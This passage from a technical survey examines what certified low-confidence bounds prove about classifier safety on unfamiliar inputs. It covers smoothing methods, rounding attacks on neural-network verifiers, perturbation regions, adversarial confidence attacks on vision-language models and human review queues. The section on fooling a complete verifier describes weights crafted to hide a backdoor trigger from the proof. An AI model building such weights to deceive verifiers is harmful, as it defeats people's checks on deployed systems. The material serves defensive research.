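Other recent work needs less sampling but gives a weaker guarantee. In RRISE, Park and colleagues train a second network to predict, in one pass, how often the original network would choose each label under noise. They then compare these predictions with sampled values on a set of calibration images and subtract a fixed safety margin. This gives a lower bound on the top label's share of the votes, and hence a certified radius for that label.

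On CIFAR-10, RRISE certified 70.3% of test images with the correct label, compared with 70.9% for 10,000 noisy passes per image. After about 50,000 images, the computation RRISE saves makes up for the computation used to prepare the second network. But this comparison allows up to 25% of the bounds to be wrong.

ProxC, the method in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), guarantees a chosen limit on a different error rate, the share of future inputs that pass a test even though a perturbation has changed their label. This test replaces the computationally demanding certificate and can be as simple as checking whether the confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a calibrated threshold. In the simplest version, a 5% limit for l2 changes of up to 0.14 with σ = 0.5 requires an error rate of at most 2.7% in calibration, because the smoothing bound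 shows that such changes can raise a 2.7% rate to at most 5%.

On ImageNet, ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% of images using 2,000 passes per image. ProxC approved 56.1% using 51 passes, 50 of them to choose the label. A version that falls back on full smoothing when the quick test fails approved 72.4%, using 829 passes on average.

RRISE and ProxC give statistical guarantees that limit errors only on average over inputs that resemble the calibration images. These guarantees are weaker than that of ordinary smoothing, whose failure probability applies to each input separately. RRISE and ProxC also certify labels rather than low confidence.

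Adapting these methods to low confidence would require calibration images that represent the unfamiliar inputs the system will receive, which its designers usually don't have. Even a representative mixture would not be enough, because if one input in a hundred is unfamiliar, a 5% limit on the overall error rate allows the method to be wrong about all the unfamiliar ones.

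## What a certified bound shows about safety on unfamiliar inputs

The certified bound of 22.7% shows that a system using GOOD80 with a 25% threshold would, in exact arithmetic, ask a person about every image in the ball around the chimpanzee. To conclude that the system is safe on unfamiliar inputs, one also has to assume that:

1. the deployed program computes the function that the verifier analysed;
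2. real changes to inputs stay inside the certified ball;
3. the certified images represent the unfamiliar inputs that the system will meet;
4. low confidence separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones;
5. the system does something safe whenever the confidence is low.

The bound proves none of these assumptions.

### Rounding

Verifiers usually model a network in exact real arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds after almost every operation. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this difference to refute label certificates. They took images that the complete verifier MIPVerify had certified and dimmed each one until its certificate only just held. The worst point in the certified ball around the dimmed image then had a margin close to zero, so tiny random changes to its pixels could make rounding flip the label. They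 tested 64 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 with each of five convolution implementations. In 82 of the 320 combinations, they found an image in the certified ball with a different label.

Certificates from looser bounds tolerate more rounding error. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, so the attack refuted no CROWN certificate. A confidence bound well below the threshold also tolerates more rounding error. If rounding changes each logit by at most $\eta$, adding $2\eta$ to every $D_{kj}$ makes the bound valid for the deployed network, apart from a much smaller error in the softmax. If every $D_{kj}$ is 0.972, as in the symmetrical example for the chimpanzee, the bound stays at or below 25% for any $\eta$ up to 0.063. By comparison, the largest logit margin that Jia and Rinard's search overcame was 0.00032.

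This margin for rounding error does not protect against someone who designs the weights to deceive the verifier. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes a network in which one neuron computes $\omega-\omega+1$ for a huge $\omega$. Double-precision numbers have 53 significant binary digits, so for $\omega=2^{54}$ the sum $\omega+1$ rounds back to $\omega$. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1. MIPVerify's solver adds the terms in a different order and gets 0, so its proof omits everything that this neuron triggers. The trick worked with three different solvers on all 8,500 settings tested. It can also hide a switch in a digit classifier that turns on when the top-left pixel, which is black in every MNIST image, exceeds 0.05.

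Exact arithmetic prevents this error in the verifier. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proposes that verifiers export each step of a proof as a list of fractions, which a short program can check without rounding. For the two-neuron network, the linear relaxation gives three inequalities:

$$h_1-\tfrac12x_1-\tfrac12x_2\le\tfrac12,\qquad h_2-\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2\le\tfrac12,\qquad x_1\le\tfrac12 .$$

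The certificate is the list of multipliers (1, 1, 1). Multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results gives $h_1+h_2\le\tfrac32$, the bound found earlier. The checker only has to confirm that no multiplier is negative and that the sum is correct. A solver can search for the multipliers in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, because a wrong list fails the check. For a low-confidence guarantee, the checker would also need to replace the exponential in the softmax with a fraction that errs on the safe side. Gokavarapu's worked examples have only one or two ReLUs, far fewer than an image classifier.

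A rational certificate still describes the exact network, and the deployed one rounds. Take a two-class network with equal logits, and add this term to one of them:

$$20\,\big(1-((1+2^{54})-2^{54})\big).$$

In exact arithmetic the term is zero, so a correct certificate puts the confidence at 50%. A double-precision program that evaluates the term in the order set by the brackets gets 20 instead of zero, and so computes a confidence of almost 100%.

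Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, produced a similar effect in a trained digit classifier by adding a million to every neuron of the last hidden layer and cancelling the addition in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but a search refuted 24 of the 9,549 label certificates. The search refuted 7.9% of the certificates for a CIFAR-10 network changed in the same way, and none for the original networks at the usual radii.

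To fix this, Murray computes a bound like $\eta$ for the whole ball and requires the label's margin to exceed the rounding error as well. This takes milliseconds per image. Rounding the verifier's bounds outwards can also cover the network's own rounding errors, but only if the verifier is given the details of how the program computes. Common file formats for networks, such as ONNX, lack these details, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend that developers of sound verifiers state which implementations their results cover.

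Rounding is a minor concern for a network that its owner trained honestly and certified with a clear margin. But certifying weights from an untrusted source requires a proof about the program that actually runs, including its rounding.

### Changes outside the ball

The guarantee fits nearly invisible tampering with an image file much better than changes in light or viewpoint. Brightening an image by 2% changes a pixel of value 0.8 by 0.016, which takes the image outside the ball of radius 0.01 used for CIFAR-10. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel changes some pixels by 1 where black meets white, more than three times the larger radius of 0.3 used for MNIST. A small rotation has a similar effect along sharp edges, and a sticker can replace a whole group of pixels. Most of the images inside the ball, meanwhile, differ from the original by faint noise patterns that a camera would almost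 never produce.

The methods also apply to regions other than such balls, because the soundness proof for IBP holds for any starting box. For a 5 × 5 patch at a known position, the box lets the patch's pixels range from 0 to 1 and fixes the others. A 32 × 32 image has 784 positions for the patch, so IBP can check them all with about as much compute as 1,600 ordinary forward passes.

Describing a change in brightness takes only one variable, a factor $c$ that multiplies every pixel and lies in a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Linear relaxation can track how all the pixels depend on $c$, and the range of a single variable is easy to split. The verifier can treat the angle of a rotation the same way if it also bounds the pixel values that the program computes by interpolation.

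The resulting bounds might be too loose to be useful, because GOOD and ProoD were trained to have tight bounds on small balls, not on patches whose pixels can range from black to white. Guarantees for systems that detect altered inputs also depend on the choice of region. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) covers changes of limited Euclidean length and mentions a separate method, CrossCert, for patches.

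Rotating a photograph of a chimpanzee can move it outside the certified ball, but this is not itself a failure of a low-confidence guarantee. The rotated photograph is another unfamiliar image, and the network may well have low confidence on it too. It only lacks a certificate, like any other image that nobody tested in advance.

### Images without certificates

Published certificates cover balls around images that researchers chose. Even 10,000 balls of radius 0.01 fill less than one part in $10^{5000}$ of the space of CIFAR-sized images. Most images in that space look like noise, so volume is a strict measure of coverage, but unfamiliar photographs will almost always lie outside the balls too.

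Statistics can extend the result to new images from the same source. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality for this purpose, in a setting with random changes to the input. The same step works for worst-case certificates. If $m$ images are independent random draws from a source and $s$ of them have a certificate, then with probability at least $1-\psi$ the certified share of the whole source is at least

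$$\frac sm-\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\log\frac2\psi}\,.$$

If 9,000 of 10,000 images are certified and $\psi=1\%$, a new image from the same source has at least an 88.4% chance of being certifiable, even though nobody has run the verifier on it.

The inequality does not help when the source of the inputs changes, and unfamiliar inputs have no single source. Bitterwolf and colleagues found useful guarantees on most of the datasets that GOOD had not seen in training, but no theorem extends this result to other datasets. Their MNIST network has nearly perfect guarantees against grey photographs and almost none against handwritten letters. A machine that reads digits from paper forms is far more likely to receive a letter than a photograph, so an average over both test sets would make its guarantee look much better than it is for the inputs it receives.

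The best available approach is to choose test sets from the intended use, including the unfamiliar inputs that are hardest to tell from familiar ones, and to report the certified share for each set separately. This reduces the risk of unexpected failures, but it cannot cover kinds of input nobody thought of.

### The altered input and the original

Suppose someone changes the chimpanzee photograph by at most 0.01 per pixel and sends it to GOOD80. The system receives only the altered image, so it cannot look up the original's certificate or measure how far the pixels have moved. It computes its confidence on the altered image. The earlier proof shows that this confidence is at most 22.7%, so the system asks a person.

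Now suppose the original is a different unfamiliar image, with a confidence of 20% and a certified radius of only 0.002 at the 25% threshold. A change of 0.01 may raise its confidence to 80%, and the system would accept the result. The guarantee covers an altered image only if the alteration is no larger than the original's certified radius. If the system accepts an image, we can therefore conclude that it is not within the certified radius of any image, but it may still be unfamiliar.

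Running the same verifier on the received image would not settle the matter. Around an image with 80% confidence, the upper bound must be at least 80%, whatever the original was. A *lower* bound is more informative. If $y$ is the predicted class, then everywhere in the ball around the received image

$$p_y \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\ne y}\exp(D_{jy})}\,.$$

Distance is symmetric, so the original lies in this ball. If the lower bound is above 25%, the original's confidence was already above 25%, so the alteration did not raise it over the threshold. With ten classes, confidence stays above 25% if the logit of $y$ leads each of the others by more than 1.10 throughout the ball. A system that accepted only images that pass this test would be protected from such changes around every original, whether or not the original has a certificate.

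This protection would also mean rejecting some genuine images. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* makes a similar tradeoff for label attacks. Its detector provably rejects every successful attack within its limit, but it also rejects some unaltered inputs. GOOD80 would probably reject a great many genuine images, because its training tightens the intervals around unrelated images, not around dogs and cats. The test also cannot catch an unfamiliar image that received high confidence before anyone altered it.

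Statistical certificates depend on the hidden original input in a different way. ProxC, a method by Zargarbashi and colleagues, requires the original input to come from the same distribution as the calibration data, but the altered input may come from a different one. Its error limit holds on average over possible calibration sets, so the error rate for a particular set can exceed it.

### Familiar inputs with low confidence

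A network that is unconfident everywhere satisfies every low-confidence certificate, and even GOOD becomes much less confident on its own classes. Some of this drop is unavoidable where familiar and unrelated images overlap. If a photograph of a dog is equally likely to come from either set, even an ideal network trained on ten classes with an equally weighted outlier-exposure loss would give it only 55% confidence.

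An attacker can also push familiar inputs below the confidence threshold. The certificate does not limit this, because it provides only an upper bound on confidence, and only around unfamiliar images. A nearly invisible change to a picture of a dog could make the system alert a person unnecessarily.

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests WARDEN, a detector that updates its own reference data as it runs. WARDEN's certificates limit false alarms on familiar inputs and keep outliers out of the reference data, but they don't limit how many outliers it misses. When an attack moved each outlier three quarters of the way towards its nearest familiar example, the share of outliers that WARDEN detected fell from 61.5% to 0.4%, even though both certificates still held.

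Using a robustly trained classifier in ProoD helps protect the labels of familiar images but not their confidence, which the detector can lower without changing the label. Full protection would need a lower bound on the final confidence around familiar images, and training for that would probably reduce accuracy, as training for label robustness does.

### Confidence in vision-language models

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on the confidence of four models that answer questions about images. It used three sets of questions and seven measures of confidence, from the probability of the answer's words to small networks applied to the model's internal state, for 84 combinations of model, question set and measure. The attack changed pixels by at most 8/255 and had to leave the answer exactly the same.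 It lowered confidence in correct answers and raised it in wrong ones.

Without an attack, a random correct answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one 72% to 83% of the time. These figures are medians over the seven confidence measures for each model and question set. When the attacker knew which answers were correct, the median was 9% or less in every case. An attacker who had to guess which answers were correct from the model's own confidence still brought two of the seven measures below 50% in every case.

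Khanmohammadi and colleagues then asked whether any measure could have a uniform certificate. Suppose an attacker who leaves the answer unchanged can never move the confidence at any input by more than $\gamma$. A correct answer's confidence can then fall by at most $\gamma$ and a wrong answer's can rise by at most $\gamma$, so any pair whose original gap is larger than $2\gamma$ keeps its order. If enough pairs have such gaps, the measure provably remains useful. For each combination, they computed the largest $\gamma$ at which the measure would still provably beat a ranking based on the text of the answer alone. A single image whose confidence moves by more than this $\gamma$ refutes the certificate.

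The attack found such an image in 83 of the 84 combinations. In the remaining one, the measure was worse than the text-based ranking even without an attack, so no certificate was possible. In the typical combination, about two thirds of the images that the attack could test moved too far. In the closest case, the measure moved by 0.027 on average, below the limit of 0.040, but its largest movement was 0.137. A uniform certificate is sufficient but not necessary for a useful measure, and the measure in this case still ranked answers slightly better than chance under attack.

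The uniform certificate is quite different from a low-confidence guarantee:

| | Low-confidence guarantee | Uniform certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | the highest confidence | movement up or down |
| Where | balls around chosen unfamiliar images | every input |
| The label or answer | may change | must stay the same |
| What it should separate | familiar from unfamiliar inputs | correct from wrong answers |

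Suppose a confidence measure stays below 23% around the chimpanzee but can fall from 100% to 40% near a photograph of a dog. It satisfies the low-confidence guarantee at 25%, but a 60-point drop is far too large for a useful uniform certificate. Another measure might give correct answers 90% and wrong ones 60%, and never change by more than 5 points. This measure satisfies the uniform certificate without having a low-confidence guarantee at 25% around any input.

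The study is evidence that confidence on familiar inputs is easy to manipulate when no bound limits it. It did not test GOOD or ProoD, so it does not refute their certificates. A separate model that checked the answers did not solve the problem. Its average AUC fell from 65.5% to 57.1% when the attack targeted only the answering model, and to 28.7% when the attacker could also use the checker's gradients. ProoD also uses a separate network for its check, but its guarantee comes from the bound on that network and holds even if the attacker knows every weight.

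### What the system does next

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested only the classifier's confidence, not how a system responds to it. Asking a person when confidence is low is safe only if that person has the time and attention to notice what is wrong.

Proof that a system always refers unfamiliar images to a person may do little for safety if false alarms lead the reviewer to approve everything out of habit. Suppose a system receives 10,000 images a day, of which ten are unfamiliar, and its threshold refers 5% of the familiar ones. The reviewer then sees about fifty familiar images for every unfamiliar one. ProoD's certified false positive rate at this threshold is still close to 100%, so a useful guarantee needs a higher threshold. If that threshold refers 30% of the familiar images, the ratio rises to about 300 to one.

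Attacks can make it harmful to reject low-confidence answers. Khanmohammadi and colleagues attacked a filter that accepted only confident answers, using thresholds fixed in advance. For every model and question set, the answers accepted under attack were less accurate than the full set of answers.

An operator can test the response to low confidence separately from the network, for example by adding images known to be unfamiliar to the reviewer's queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. The response also has to be safe when nothing unfamiliar is present, because an attacker who can lower the confidence on ordinary images can choose when to trigger it. Braking unnecessarily on a motorway can cause a crash, while referring a scan to a doctor unnecessarily takes some extra time.
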